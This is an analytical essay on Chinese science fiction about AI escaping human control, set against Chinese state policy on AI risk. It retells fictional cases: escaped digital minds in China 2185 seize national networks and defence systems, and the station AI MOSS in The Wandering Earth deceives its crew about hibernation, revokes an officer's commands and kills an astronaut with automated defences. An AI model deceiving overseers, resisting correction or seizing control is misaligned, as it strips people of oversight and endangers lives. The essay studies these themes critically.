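# Chinese science fiction and stories of AI escaping human control

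## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Chinese science fiction has brought stories of artificial intelligence (AI) escaping human control to a very large audience. The best-known of these AIs is MOSS, the computer that runs a space station in *The Wandering Earth*, Frant Gwo's 2019 film loosely based on a story by the novelist Liu Cixin. One claim about such works is that fiction served as a tolerated channel, meaning that ideas met less political control there than elsewhere. On this view, Chinese writers and film-makers could portray AI as a threat to humanity without political scrutiny between roughly 2014 and 2022, before the authorities took up the subject themselves.

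Taken literally, "without political scrutiny" cannot be true of a film shown in Chinese cinemas, because the state must approve every film in a pre-release review. The state also owns China Film Group Corporation, which produced and distributed *The Wandering Earth*. Officials therefore saw MOSS and approved the film. It is still unclear whether they were more lenient toward the idea in a film than they would have been in a newspaper or a lecture, and whether the film affected what anyone thought about real machines.

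### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct, stop or take back power from an AI system. The Chinese word 失控 (*shikong*) has a broader meaning. When Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), he found no settled definition of the word for AI in the Chinese literature. He proposed that an AI system is out of control when it fails to run according to the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. An ordinary malfunction would meet the first condition. Li also applied the word to terrorists learning from an AI model how to build a chemical weapon. In that case, people have lost control of the knowledge, though the model may have done exactly what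 its user asked. A Chinese text that uses 失控 therefore may not be about AI taking power.

A rogue AI acts against the people entitled to direct it. An AI that carries out harmful orders poses a different problem, because somebody still commands it and could in principle call it off. The difference has political weight in fiction. If a machine turns on its makers, the story can blame the machine. If a machine faithfully executes a cruel plan, the audience may ask who approved the plan, and a censor has more reason to worry about questions concerning rulers than about questions concerning computers. (This is an inference from the censor's incentives; it is not a documented rule.)

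MOSS, the AI in the film *The Wandering Earth*, is hard to classify. Liu, Waisbich and colleagues (2020), in a collection of scholarly essays also titled *The Wandering Earth*, introduce MOSS as a rogue system with a secret agenda, but whether it is rogue depends on whose orders it is following.

### Liu Cixin and the 2019 film

Liu Cixin, born in 1963, worked as a computer engineer at a power station in Shanxi province while he wrote his early fiction. He became China's most famous science fiction author with *The Three-Body Problem*, a novel about contact with a hostile alien civilisation. In 2015 its English translation made him the first Asian writer to win the Hugo Award for best novel. His story "The Wandering Earth" appeared in 2000 and won that year's Galaxy Award, the leading Chinese prize for the genre. In it, humanity drives the Earth out of the Solar System to escape a catastrophe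 in the Sun.

The film keeps that premise but changes much of the rest. Petrus Liu and colleagues point out that the story's narrator is an unimportant everyman and its astronaut father leaves the family for an affair, while the film's astronaut father sacrifices himself to save the planet. Liu Cixin was one of the producers but has no credit for the script. MOSS's actions in the film are therefore evidence about its writers and the officials who approved their work, and only indirect evidence about Liu Cixin's view of AI.

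*The Wandering Earth* opened on 5 February 2019, the first day of the Chinese New Year. It took about $663 million in China, second only to the animated film *Ne Zha* among that year's Chinese releases, and some $700 million worldwide on a budget of $50 million. In September 2020 it was still the third highest-grossing Chinese film, according to Petrus Liu and colleagues. Assuming a seat cost six to seven dollars, it sold between 95 and 110 million tickets in China. The number of people would be somewhat lower, since some went twice. This figure indicates how many people were exposed to MOSS, the film's computer, but it is a poor measure of how much attention they paid to it, because the film is a rescue story about a father, a son and a planet on course to hit Jupiter, and the computer is one obstacle among several.

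### What the Chinese state said about AI risk

At the start of the period, China had almost no national AI strategy. One of its earliest AI plans, from May 2016, is available in English as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2022), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It was meant to bring AI into homes, cars, wearable devices, robots and security systems.

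A year later, the State Council, China's cabinet, gave more space to risk in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which it completed on 8 July 2017 and released on 20 July. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the cabinet expected AI to change employment, disturb legal and social theories, violate privacy and complicate international relations, and it asked for development that was "safe, reliable, and controllable". In a passage on international cooperation, it also promised to study "robot alienation" as a problem common to all countries. That phrase comes closer to the idea of rebellious machines, but the plan does not define it. The plan closes with a call for "public opinion guidance" to build a consensus throughout society on the healthy development of AI. An official who applied this instruction strictly might have objected to a holiday blockbuster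 with a menacing computer, but the film still opened a year and a half later.

Three further texts followed before 2022:

- On 17 June 2019 a state committee of specialists issued eight principles for responsible AI, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则*. "Safe and controllable" was one of the eight. The committee also told developers to avoid misuse and prohibited abuse and malicious use, all of which are things that people do with AI.
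- On 5 January 2021 the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published guidelines on the ethical risks of AI. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, summarises those risks as harm to social values, individual rights and fairness, and blurred responsibility.
- On 25 September 2021 the specialist committee added a set of ethical norms. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), listed "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" among its six basic requirements. The translators of CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) noted that the committee named no means of enforcement and no punishments.

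Chinese officials were already asking for controllable AI before 2023, beginning in 2017. They mostly treated control as a quality that a good product should have, alongside privacy and fairness. Their wording would have given only loose support to a writer who warned of AI seizing power.

Official endorsement, by contrast, means that the Chinese leadership openly treats AI loss of control as a real risk. A general wish for "controllable" technology does not count, because the cabinet had already expressed it in 2017. The usual starting point is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023. The committee TC260 used much plainer wording in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, released on 9 September 2024 to put the initiative into practice. The framework lists the risk that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power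 and try to seize control from humans. It covers the use of AI to build weapons under a separate heading, so it makes much the same distinction between a rogue system and a misused one.

Several details reduce the weight of this text. The committee's English version refers to "a risk", but the Chinese original is more guarded. *Responding to AI Risks* (China Media Project, 2024) translates it as "it is not ruled out". The newsletter AI Safety in China observed that the recommended technical measures largely lack provisions aimed at such risks. TC260 classed loss of control among "ethical risks", and its advice for that whole group begins with filtering training data and verifying outputs. A standards committee also ranks well below the leadership, and its framework is guidance without the force of law.

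Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, according to Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, in the state newspaper *China Daily*. In the passages that Tsinghua CISS reproduces, the drafters went further than in the first version. They allowed for a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence, called for strict prevention of any loss of control that could threaten human survival, and wanted developers to test regularly whether a model might pose such a risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took the new version as a sign of growing concern over loss of control. Enthusiasm for the technology also grew. In *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), China's State Council set adoption targets for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The phrase "safe and controllable"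 appears among the document's general aims, much as it did in 2017.

On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, answered a reporter's question about American demands that technology companies give the US military unrestricted use of their AI. He said such a course could lead to technology running out of control and even make the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* come true. The ministry published his answer under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, a call to keep military AI under human direction and prevent loss of control. The English version adds a demand that all relevant weapon systems be under human control. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) led with that demand the same day.

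Jiang's answer meets the standard for official endorsement, but loss of control was only one charge in his list against the United States. Another was the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, which concerns people misusing AI that they still control. An American film suited an answer about American conduct, so it would be rash to conclude anything from his not mentioning MOSS. China's diplomats also did not ask for a halt to military AI. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) records that Shen, the ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations meeting on 15 June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend.

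### Three versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is only that the authorities allowed stories about AI escaping human control. Published stories and released films on the theme would support it, while bans or cuts aimed at the theme itself would count against it. A single film on the scale of *The Wandering Earth* is nearly enough to establish it, provided MOSS really is out of human control. But the authorities could have allowed such stories for several reasons. Censors may have thought the idea harmless wherever it appeared, in which case they weren't giving fiction special treatment. Nor was the permission permanent, since a political campaign had targeted science fiction in 1983.

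The phrase "tolerated channel" properly describes only the comparative version of the claim, that stories about AI escaping human control met less political restriction than the same idea did outside fiction. Testing this requires pairs of works from the same years, such as a novel and an essay that both warn of AI taking power, and a record of what happened to each. The claim gains support if editors or officials suppressed the essay and left the novel alone. It fails if scientists and journalists published the same warning freely, however many novels there were. The comparison has to rest on 2014 to 2022, because once state bodies were issuing the warning themselves, an author no longer needed to use fiction to repeat it safely.

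Self-censorship makes this harder. When an author omits something because he expects refusal or punishment, there is no deleted article to find, and a shortage of non-fiction warnings could equally reflect a lack of interest. Testimony from editors and authors about what they avoided would help to distinguish the two explanations. The official record before 2023 gives some reason to doubt the comparative version of the claim. The state called for controllable AI in its own plans, so it had no obvious motive to punish a professor for asking whether AI would stay controllable. It had a clearer motive to discourage alarm that might slow the industry, and the 2017 instruction on public opinion would have given it the means.

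The strong version is that audiences used these stories to think about real AI. It could be true even if the comparative version were false, because a film can shape how people think about a risk that everyone is free to discuss. It would be supported by comments in which viewers connect MOSS with actual systems or laboratories, or discuss whether people could switch such a machine off. Surveys that link concern about AI to the films would also support it, though worried people may simply be fonder of science fiction. Comments confined to the plot, the special effects or national pride would weigh against it.

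The second film reached cinemas in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, so a viewer who compared MOSS with a chatbot that month may have done so because of ChatGPT. Remarks from 2019 to 2022 are therefore better evidence, and one early set does not favour the strong version of the claim. Petrus Liu and colleagues, writing in 2020, read the first film chiefly as a work about China's place in the world, gender and the family. They gave nearly as much attention to the climate crisis and the pandemic, but mentioned the computer only briefly. However, they had set out to study gender and geopolitics, and several of them worked outside China, so their brief treatment of AI is weak evidence about what ordinary Chinese viewers noticed.

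## Artificial intelligence in Liu Cixin's fiction

The makers of the 2019 film *The Wandering Earth* added the thinking machine MOSS. In Liu Cixin's novella of the same name, no machine makes its own decisions, and people build and run the engines that push the planet. The crisis near the end is political, as a growing part of the population comes to believe that the government invented the coming solar disaster to keep itself in power. The rebels win and leave the last five thousand or so defenders of the project to freeze to death on the ice. Soon afterwards the Sun erupts, as the scientists had predicted. The story could be read as a warning about distrust of experts, but hardly as one about computers. Liu's remark in 2026 that *The Wandering Earth* is his clearest example of AI therefore fits the films far better than the novella.

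He had come much closer to the idea in 1989 with his first novel, *China 2185*, in which a mind inside a computer escapes onto the national network and nearly destroys the country.

### The digital minds of *China 2185*

Accounts of when Liu wrote the book differ slightly. According to the introduction to *A translation of the prologue from “China 2185” by Liu Cixin* (2019), he started it in 1985 and finished in 1989, two months before the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. The literary scholar Mingwei Song (2015) writes in *After 1989* that he did not start until February 1989.

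In the prologue, a young engineer known as M102 bribes the old watchman at Mao Zedong's mausoleum with a bottle of liquor and scans Mao's brain. His scanner records the position of every molecule, and a program at his institute then simulates their behavior. His colleagues have already tried this on a bottle of milk, and the simulated milk went sour after three days. M102 wants to know what a simulated brain would do. He already has scans of five other brains.

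Nobody designs or trains these minds, which are copies of dead men. Whether they count as AI is partly a matter of taste. The *Translator's Foreword*, by a fan who translated the novel into English, describes the breakthrough as an advance in artificial intelligence. The minds are certainly programs that nobody understands, but they have human memories and grudges, and the novel's supreme court gives them Chinese citizenship. That makes "rogue AI" an awkward label, since nobody is entitled to direct a citizen as an owner directs a machine.

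*A translation of chapter 8 from "China 2185" by Liu Cixin* (2019) is mostly about the decision to let them out. China in 2185 is a direct democracy of two billion citizens, who meet by logging on at 800 million terminals. A central computer under the Great Hall of the People condenses what they say into a dozen statements for the head of state, leaving out opinions that too few people share. This gives the computer considerable influence over policy, yet it behaves perfectly throughout the chapter, and Liu describes it as a wonder of the age.

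The government has been keeping the six minds on one isolated machine. At this point, a quarter of the citizens call this illegal house arrest, while 73 per cent say it would be reckless to let such "self-generating software" into the national network. They argue that industry, farming, transport and defence all run on that network, and that human technology cannot yet control the minds' code.

It loses the majority over a point of procedure. The citizens ask whether the six are attending the congress, as all citizens may, and learn that the government has denied them even the means to send a message. The president admits she has no legal basis for this but pleads that a leader must sometimes treat her country like thin ice. The crowd accuses her of distrusting the whole republic. The motion to admit the six passes by 51.39 per cent to 48.61, a margin of about 56 million votes. A lieutenant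 throws the switch and types a request that the six send messages only to the central computer and stay out of the network beyond it. An old man among them tells him not to worry, since they won't go anywhere.

The president then tells the citizens that the ruling party will not recommend the six as officials or as head of state at the next regular congress. Ninety-three per cent approve, partly because such a leader "could easily expand its power" and would be hard to control, although 54 per cent expect a digital leader to be inevitable one day. The catastrophe begins just after this exchange. The citizens understand the danger quite well, and nobody tricks them into forgetting it. They connect the minds because a question about rights has come to seem more urgent, and from then on their safety depends on a promise. This is a more plausible account of how people might give up control of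 a powerful system than most stories in which a computer simply becomes conscious and hostile.

In Song's account, the mind of one ordinary old man copies itself millions of times and founds a Republic of Huaxia (an old name for China) inside the network. The republic lives through 850 years in two hours, about 3.7 million times the speed of life outside. Hang Tu (2022), in *Long Live Chairman Mao*, instead holds all five of the minds revived alongside Mao responsible and describes them as party elders. The fan translator and Wikipedia's *China 2185* also describe a single mind escaping. In the Wikipedia article, he is a man of 185 who killed himself after a quarrel with his great-grandson. The version with one mind responsible is probably right.

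The rebels impose an old man's values. Tu describes how they use the country's security systems to smash neon lights, take down bikini advertisements and close nightclubs, while broadcasting lessons on sexual morality and hard work. They also seize the defence network. The Soviet Union, which still exists in this future, prepares a nuclear strike to stop the contagion from spreading.

The president has one weapon left, a system called the "Bottle's Cork" that can cut the power to every network in China at once. According to Wikipedia, which gives the fullest account of the ending, the digital rebels attack the hall to kill her before she can use it, but teenagers on flying motorbikes break the siege and take her to a secret base. When she cuts the power, the copies vanish, but much of industry is wrecked and a great many people die. To deter the other powers, she has submarines fire unarmed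 missiles into the Pacific. Then she talks to Mao's mind, which took no part in the uprising and tells her that eternal life is just eternal death. She decides that the next national network will not be open to everyone.

For a few hours China loses control and has no ordinary means of stopping the rebels, but it can still shut down the network. The shutdown restores control but does great harm, because the country had come to depend on the network.

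Scholars have mostly read the novel as being about something other than AI. Li Hua, whom Tu cites, reads the puritanical rebels as a caricature of the 1980s campaign against "spiritual pollution", which had targeted science fiction. Tu himself finds in the novel a doubt about whether a democracy that honours everyone's rights can defend itself. *Imagining Modernity in the 1980s*, a journal article on the novel, treats the war as a clash between modern nationalism and an older loyalty to Chinese culture. These readings fit the plot, because the rebels want what an angry great-grandfather wants, and computers let him act quickly and in large numbers. If Liu had given the escaped program goals that no human shared, the satire would have had no human target.

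### Sophons and other obedient machines

*The Three-Body Problem* and its two sequels, which appeared between 2006 and 2010, made Liu famous, and they contain enormously powerful artificial minds. The Trisolarans, aliens from the nearest star system, have sent a fleet to conquer the Earth. It will take about four centuries to arrive, and they fear that human science will overtake theirs before then. They build the sophons to prevent this.

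The Trisolarans make a sophon from a single proton. They unfold it out of its hidden dimensions into a sheet large enough to wrap around a planet, etch circuits onto the sheet, and fold it up again. The result is an intelligent computer the size of a proton that can travel at almost the speed of light. On Earth, sophons spoil the results of particle accelerators, so physicists can learn nothing new about the structure of matter. They also watch and listen everywhere, and report home instantly through partner sophons that stayed behind. They cannot read thoughts, so people can keep secrets only in their own minds. In the third novel, sophons operate a robot that looks like a woman, which serves first as the Trisolarans' ambassador and later as overseer of the defeated human race.

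Humans cannot correct or stop the sophons, but this is not a loss of control, because humans never controlled them. The Trisolaran government does, and it could call them off at any time. The sophons are faithful tools of an enemy, much like a spy network, and humanity fears their makers' intentions. The trilogy does include a scene in which something turns on those who released it. While the Trisolarans are building the sophons, a botched attempt to unfold a proton releases an intelligence that already lived inside it, rather than one they had built. The intelligence forms itself into a giant mirror and burns the Trisolaran capital with focused sunlight before the fleet destroys it.

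One subplot of the second novel, *The Dark Forest*, fits the idea of lost control better. Human followers of the aliens write a computer virus to murder the hero, Luo Ji. When he wakes after nearly two centuries in hibernation, the virus recognises him and turns one everyday machine after another against him. Liu used much the same device for black comedy in the story "Curse 5.0". A jilted woman writes a harmless virus to insult her former boyfriend, and other programmers later upgrade it until it can kill a person through networked appliances. Two destitute science fiction writers, one named Liu Cixin, then change the target from one man to everybody in the city of Taiyuan.

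Both programs follow their instructions exactly, and the victims suffer because nobody can withdraw those instructions in time. People lose control without either program going rogue, and neither program is close to a superintelligence. One unpublished novel, one subplot and one comic story are a small share of Liu's work, which includes several novels and dozens of stories, most of them about physics, war and the cosmos. A looser definition might add a few more examples, but AI escaping human control was never one of his main subjects.

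### From alien contact to AI

At the start of this period, Liu called extraterrestrial intelligence "the greatest source of uncertainty for humanity's future" in his postscript to the English edition of *The Three-Body Problem*. *My life as an earth-bound alien* (Yang, 2015), a profile for *China Daily*, quotes the postscript. Liu reasoned that other great changes, such as ecological disasters, go through stages and leave people time to adjust, whereas an alien ship might appear tomorrow or not for ten thousand years. The quoted passage does not mention AI. Liu told Yang that governments should organise long-term research into how to respond to aliens, that this need not cost much, and that no country seemed to have done it.

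Readers today may well notice that people who worry about superintelligence ask for something similar. Some parts of the reasoning apply to superintelligence better than others.

Luo Ji works out the trilogy's best-known argument in *The Dark Forest*. Every civilisation wants above all to survive, and the matter in the universe is limited. Two civilisations that discover each other across interstellar space cannot verify each other's intentions, and neither can be sure that the other believes its assurances. A weaker civilisation may also overtake a stronger one in the time a message takes to travel between them. The safest course for each is therefore to stay hidden and destroy any other it finds. Song describes the result as social Darwinism combined with a Maoist mandate for self-defence and pre-emptive attack.

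Some of this applies to AI with little change. A developer may be unable to verify a very capable system's goals, and a system that is harmless this year may have a much stronger successor next year. The trilogy also contradicts the comforting belief that a more intelligent being must be kinder. Ye Wenjie, the astrophysicist who invites the Trisolarans to Earth, hopes that they are morally superior to humans. Song points out that she is the first character to discover that no such goodwill exists in the universe. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to be wise and therefore benign is making the same mistake.

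The rest applies badly to AI. Luo Ji's argument depends on strangers being light years apart, while people build AI systems themselves and can test them, alter them or decline to build them. His first axiom, the will to survive, is easy to accept for a civilisation that evolved under threat, but it needs a separate argument for a machine. His remedy of hiding is also of little use, since engineers cannot hide from a system in their own data centre. AI also looks more like the slow changes in Liu's postscript than like the alien ship, because it arrives in successive versions that people can watch. It would look more like the ship if it made the sudden leap that the Chinese safety framework of 2025 allowed for, but the postscript gives no reason to expect one.

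The way Liu's human characters behave when they control a safeguard may be more relevant to AI. In the third novel, Cheng Xin inherits a deterrent that would expose both worlds to destruction, and when the Trisolarans attack, she cannot bring herself to use it. In the earlier *China 2185*, the citizens give up their own safeguard out of respect for six people's rights. Tu connects the early novel with the later ones, arguing that in both Liu makes human moral scruples a source of mortal danger. Applied to AI, this suggests that a working off switch protects nobody if the person in charge finds it too cruel, too costly or too unpopular to use. The point is a serious one, though Liu does not apply it to AI himself.

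### Takeover plots among other Chinese writers

Liu was one author among many, and Chinese writers may not naturally imagine AI as a takeover by machines. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) starts from the observation that Hollywood's stories dominate ideas about AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, although other cultures have long imagined intelligent machines in very different ways. According to the bookseller Abbey's, the collection includes a chapter on Chinese philosophy and AI narratives, another on how Chinese thinkers viewed mechanical invention before the Qin dynasty, and a history of AI in Chinese science fiction by Yan Wu.

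Song names three recurring motifs in the "new wave", the generation of writers that includes Liu: China's rise as a one-nation utopia, the myth of its high-speed development, and a technological utopia in which people have become something other than human. His list does not include machines that overthrow their makers. AI can appear in this fiction without rebelling. In Han Song's "Regenerated Bricks" (2010), builders make intelligent bricks from the rubble of the Sichuan earthquake and human remains, and the horror comes from the dead weeping inside the walls. The bricks later help to colonise other planets.

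Han Song also imagined a nation ruled by an AI. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) summarises his novel *Red Star Over America* (2000), in which China in 2066 has become a superpower by submitting to Amando, an AI that can determine in advance how everyone's life will go and looks after everyone's happiness as best it can. People have handed over their power voluntarily because the results are good, and the arrangement fails only when aliens land and Amando proves useless against them. This could be called loss of control if the Chinese of 2066 were no longer able to dismiss Amando, though in Nummi's summary they show no wish to.

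Xia Jia's story "Goodnight, Melancholy" is far gentler than Han Song's work, in which an AI governs a country with its people's consent. A lonely woman lives with two robots that keep her company, and between the scenes at home Xia imagines the mathematician Alan Turing talking with a machine he has built. Nummi reads it as a story about emotionally intelligent AI. The woman's question is whether a machine can understand sadness, and the story has little to do with power. The two works show how widely portrayals of AI vary in Chinese science fiction.

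Darker stories did reach print on the mainland. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* describes *Artificial Gods*, an anthology that New Star Press published in about 2020, around the centenary of the word "robot". It contains 14 stories by 12 Chinese writers, several of them winners of the Galaxy Award. All the stories deal with relations between humans and AI and with worries about the future. The AI is a powerful destroyer in some and an innocent creature in others. An editor could fill a whole book with such worries in the middle of the period, which supports the weak version of the claim about fiction, that the authorities allowed these stories. Judging by Song's motifs and this anthology, takeover plots look like an established minority theme, though it would take a proper count to say how common they are.

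### Why *China 2185* stayed out of print

Liu's only book to deal at length with escaped digital minds is also the only one that no publisher has issued. Song found the text on a Chinese science fiction website in August 2014, and *Capitalist Monster and Bottled Passengers* also describes it as circulating only online. According to Wikipedia, this was still the case in 2026. The lack of a publisher might seem to show that censors disliked stories about uncontrollable AI.

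*China 2185* would be weak evidence that China suppresses stories of AI escaping human control, because other parts of the book could have deterred a publisher. A man tampers with Mao's corpse in the first scene, Chinese citizens directly elect their leader and later overrule her, and Mao passes judgement on his own revolution in the last pages. Song notes that Mao's name was removed even from the printed version of *The Three-Body Problem*, where he has only a brief part. These scholars also do not mention an editor rejecting *China 2185*, or say that Liu ever submitted it to one. He may have decided himself that it could not be published, which would be self-censorship, most likely because of Mao. The text has stayed online for years, but this is just as ambiguous, since officials may have tolerated it or may never have looked at it.

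Close reading shows that Liu had thought through the release of a dangerous digital mind by 1989, vote by vote, but we cannot learn from it whether the fans who downloaded the novel remembered the 73 per cent who warned against the connection, or only that Mao was in it. The trilogy had a far larger readership. Song reports that its last volume was on the bestseller lists of major newspapers and set off discussion across the country on television and online. He also records that Liu's fans strongly disliked Cheng Xin for her mercy and mocked her as the "saint mother", so at least some of them were arguing about whether a human being should have pressed the button.

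## MOSS in the two Wandering Earth films

Liu Cixin's readers argued over Cheng Xin because she held a terrible button and did not press it. In the film *The Wandering Earth*, the world government has already made its terrible decision by approving a plan to abandon the Earth. MOSS has begun to carry out the plan, and one astronaut tries to stop it. Whether MOSS is a rogue AI depends on who gave which orders, and when.

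### The Jupiter crisis in the 2019 film

The main story takes place in 2075. Giant engines have pushed the Earth as far as Jupiter, and the plan is to use Jupiter's gravity to swing it out of the Solar System towards Alpha Centauri, a journey of 2,500 years. Half of humanity has died, and the rest live in underground cities governed by the United Earth Government. A space station flies about 100,000 kilometres ahead of the planet to guide it.

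MOSS runs that station. It controls the crew's hibernation chambers, access to the control room, the thrusters and the evacuation procedures. It also looks after a store that, according to Area Thirty Three's *Hope is the Only Way to Guide Us Home*, holds 300,000 human embryos, 100 million crop seeds, genetic maps of every known species and digital libraries covering the whole of civilisation. The seed plan, which English-language accounts call Project Helios, is to carry this store to another world if the Earth does not survive. The station's two jobs are therefore to guide the Earth and to preserve what is needed to start again without it, and these conflict only when the Earth is about to be destroyed.

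Liu Peiqiang, a Chinese astronaut, has served aboard the station for seventeen years and is about to go home to his son, Liu Qi, when Jupiter's gravity surges. Earthquakes knock out thousands of engines, and the Earth starts to fall towards Jupiter. MOSS orders the crew into hibernation. Liu Peiqiang discovers that the station is leaving the Earth behind to become an ark, which MOSS has not told the crew.

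Liu Peiqiang breaks out of his chamber. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, other astronauts are shown trying to do the same. MOSS wakes a Russian cosmonaut, Makarov, to stop Liu, but Makarov sides with his friend. The two men climb along the outside of the station towards the control room. The station's automated defences kill Makarov on the way, and with his last effort he pushes Liu towards the hatch.

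Inside, Liu Peiqiang tries to cancel the departure, but the system revokes his commands. He accuses MOSS of defecting. MOSS answers that it has never defected and is faithfully carrying out its existing instructions. It then broadcasts a farewell to the people on Earth, telling them that the attempt to save the planet has failed.

Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and is now sucking away the Earth's oxygen, so Liu Qi, on the ground, thinks that igniting the mixture might create a shock wave that throws the Earth clear. An engineer works out how to make the engine at Sulawesi, in Indonesia, fire a beam high enough, but the team is too small to push the firing pin into place. A group of Israeli scientists has already proposed the same scheme, which was calculated to have no chance of success. Liu Peiqiang nevertheless persuades the government to use its communication channels to call for help. His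 son's adopted sister, Han Duoduo, pleads with the rescue crews who are driving home to die with their families, and hundreds of them turn round.

They get the engine to fire, but the beam falls short. The station has enough fuel to make up the difference. As TV Tropes describes the scene, Liu Peiqiang switches off the fire-extinguishing system in the control room and burns MOSS with a bottle of vodka, which Makarov had hidden in his spacesuit as a retirement present. He then flies the station into the beam, which destroys the station and kills him. Jupiter ignites and the Earth escapes.

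MOSS's last line, in the English version that TV Tropes quotes, is "It is unreasonable to expect humans to stay reasonable." The Chinese (让人类永远保持理智,确实是一种奢求) is a little sadder, and means roughly that it really is too much to hope that humans will stay rational forever. In both versions MOSS sounds like an official whose procedure someone has just wrecked, and expresses no hatred or wish to rule.

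### Rebel or servant

The plot gives some support to Petrus Liu's view of MOSS as a rogue system with a secret agenda. MOSS deceives the crew about why they are going to sleep and locks out a senior officer, and a man dies for trying to reach the controls of the ship it runs. It also abandons the station's first duty, guiding the Earth, while people there are still repairing engines. A government might approve an ark without approving all of these actions.

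MOSS's design also leads viewers who know *2001: A Space Odyssey* to expect a mutiny from the first close-up. In the control room, MOSS is a black box with a red eye, a clear reference to HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001*.

But the order to leave came from human beings. The TV Tropes entry on the film lists MOSS as the villain, but says that it acts on a decision by the members of the United Earth Government to go ahead with the seed plan. On this account their reasons are understandable too, since they want some part of humanity to survive. Sino-Cinema's *The Wandering Earth (2019)* likewise says that MOSS "has been programmed to stop" the two astronauts. If so, the secret agenda was not MOSS's own.

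MOSS's actions during the crisis are mostly consistent with this. It keeps people away from equipment, but it takes no revenge on the crew and seizes nothing on Earth. Even its secrecy can be explained innocently, or at least bureaucratically, because most of the crew presumably have families on Earth, and a planner who expected them to resist would have wanted them asleep before the station left. The film leaves open whether the government told MOSS to deceive the crew or to use lethal defences. This is the best remaining argument that MOSS rebelled, though it concerns the means rather than the decision.

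The government changes its mind in two steps. It first lets Liu Peiqiang use its channels to call for help for Sulawesi, although MOSS doubts that this will do any good. MOSS is still running at this point, and the call goes out, though an AI that had thrown off human authority would have had good reason to block it. Later the government accepts that he will destroy the station, and with it the seed plan. By then he has already burned MOSS, so MOSS never has to choose between its old instructions and a new one. Whether it turned the station round or kept going would have shown whether it still obeyed the government.

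Up to the fire, then, Liu Peiqiang is the one defying the lawful authority. He turns out to be right, and the authority later agrees with him, but MOSS is following orders when he strikes. On the evidence of the 2019 film alone, "rogue" is the wrong word for MOSS's main decision.

Loss of control is a separate test, and the result depends on whose control is meant. The crew cannot correct MOSS by ordinary means and can stop it only by arson. The government seems able to direct MOSS throughout. The difference hardly matters to the several billion people underground, because nobody has asked them whether they agree to the ark leaving, whereas the citizens of *China 2185* voted on the decision that ruined them.

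It is hard to find a malfunction in MOSS, although the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wandering Earth, The* lists "malfunctioning AIs" among the film's ingredients, which would make MOSS broken rather than rebellious or obedient. MOSS does what its planners built the station to do. Its one serious mistake is believing that nobody can save the Earth, and the government believes this too.

A stranger possibility comes from outside the film, in *Template:电影流浪地球TOP*, a chronology on the Chinese fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia. It probably draws on a hundred-year history of the film's world that the crew wrote before shooting. In the chronology, scientists in the 2020s disagree over whether to move the planet or leave by ship. The American government favours ships until hackers reveal that only people worth at least $30 million can enter the draw for tickets, and riots force it to abandon the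 plan. In 2031 a Brazilian supporter of ships, Gilmar Dos Santos, publishes a paper arguing that nobody can move the Earth. His side loses, and from 2034 he and a few others continue working in secret on long-range spacecraft and AI. Four years later their program, MOSS Origin, passes the Turing test, meaning that people cannot tell its conversation from a human's.

On that account, MOSS descends from the work of people who always thought the Earth was doomed and wanted to leave it. A machine with such a background might obey the order to leave and also have been waiting for it. It would be a servant of the government with an older loyalty, and its low estimate of the Earth's chances would deserve some suspicion. The film does nothing with this history, however, and few people can have known it when they bought a ticket. It is better evidence of how much thought somebody gave to MOSS than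 of what audiences saw. (Area Thirty Three calls MOSS American-designed, which does not match the chronology either.)

The question of whether MOSS defects has interested people with more practical concerns than film critics. The subtitle of *In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?* connects the question with military command systems and their need for early warning of rebellion.

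### The decision as a sum

MOSS and Liu Peiqiang can disagree completely without either of them wishing anybody harm. A simple calculation makes this clear.

Let S be the value of getting the store safely away, and E the value of saving the Earth with everyone on it. If the station leaves, the store survives and the Earth dies, which is worth S. If it stays, it has some chance p of saving the Earth, but the attempt uses up the store whether or not it works, as it does in the film. Staying is therefore worth pE on average. Leaving is better when S is greater than pE, which means p is less than S/E.

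The numbers in the first three rows below are illustrative, and only the zero in the last row comes from the film.

| Value of the store (S) | Value of the Earth (E) | Chance of saving the Earth (p) | pE | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Stay |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | Leave |
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 0.02 | Leave |
| 1 | any amount | 0% | 0 | Leave |

Two people who agree that the living Earth is worth a thousand times as much as the store will still choose differently if one puts the chance of rescue at 1 per cent and the other at 0.05 per cent. They can also agree on 1 per cent and disagree about values. In the third row, the decision-maker cares chiefly that humanity should not end altogether. For that purpose a ship full of embryos is half as good as a planet full of people, so it makes little sense to give up the ship for a 1 per cent chance of keeping the planet.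 Many people would find this monstrous, but it comes from caring about human survival in a particular way.

The calculation assumes that the ark will arrive, which favors leaving. Even then, a few astronauts would have to bring up 300,000 children on a planet nobody has visited. If the ark has only a one in ten chance of working, leaving is worth a tenth of S, and the second row changes from "leave" to "stay". Makarov and Liu Peiqiang might have argued for staying on those grounds, without appealing to fatherhood.

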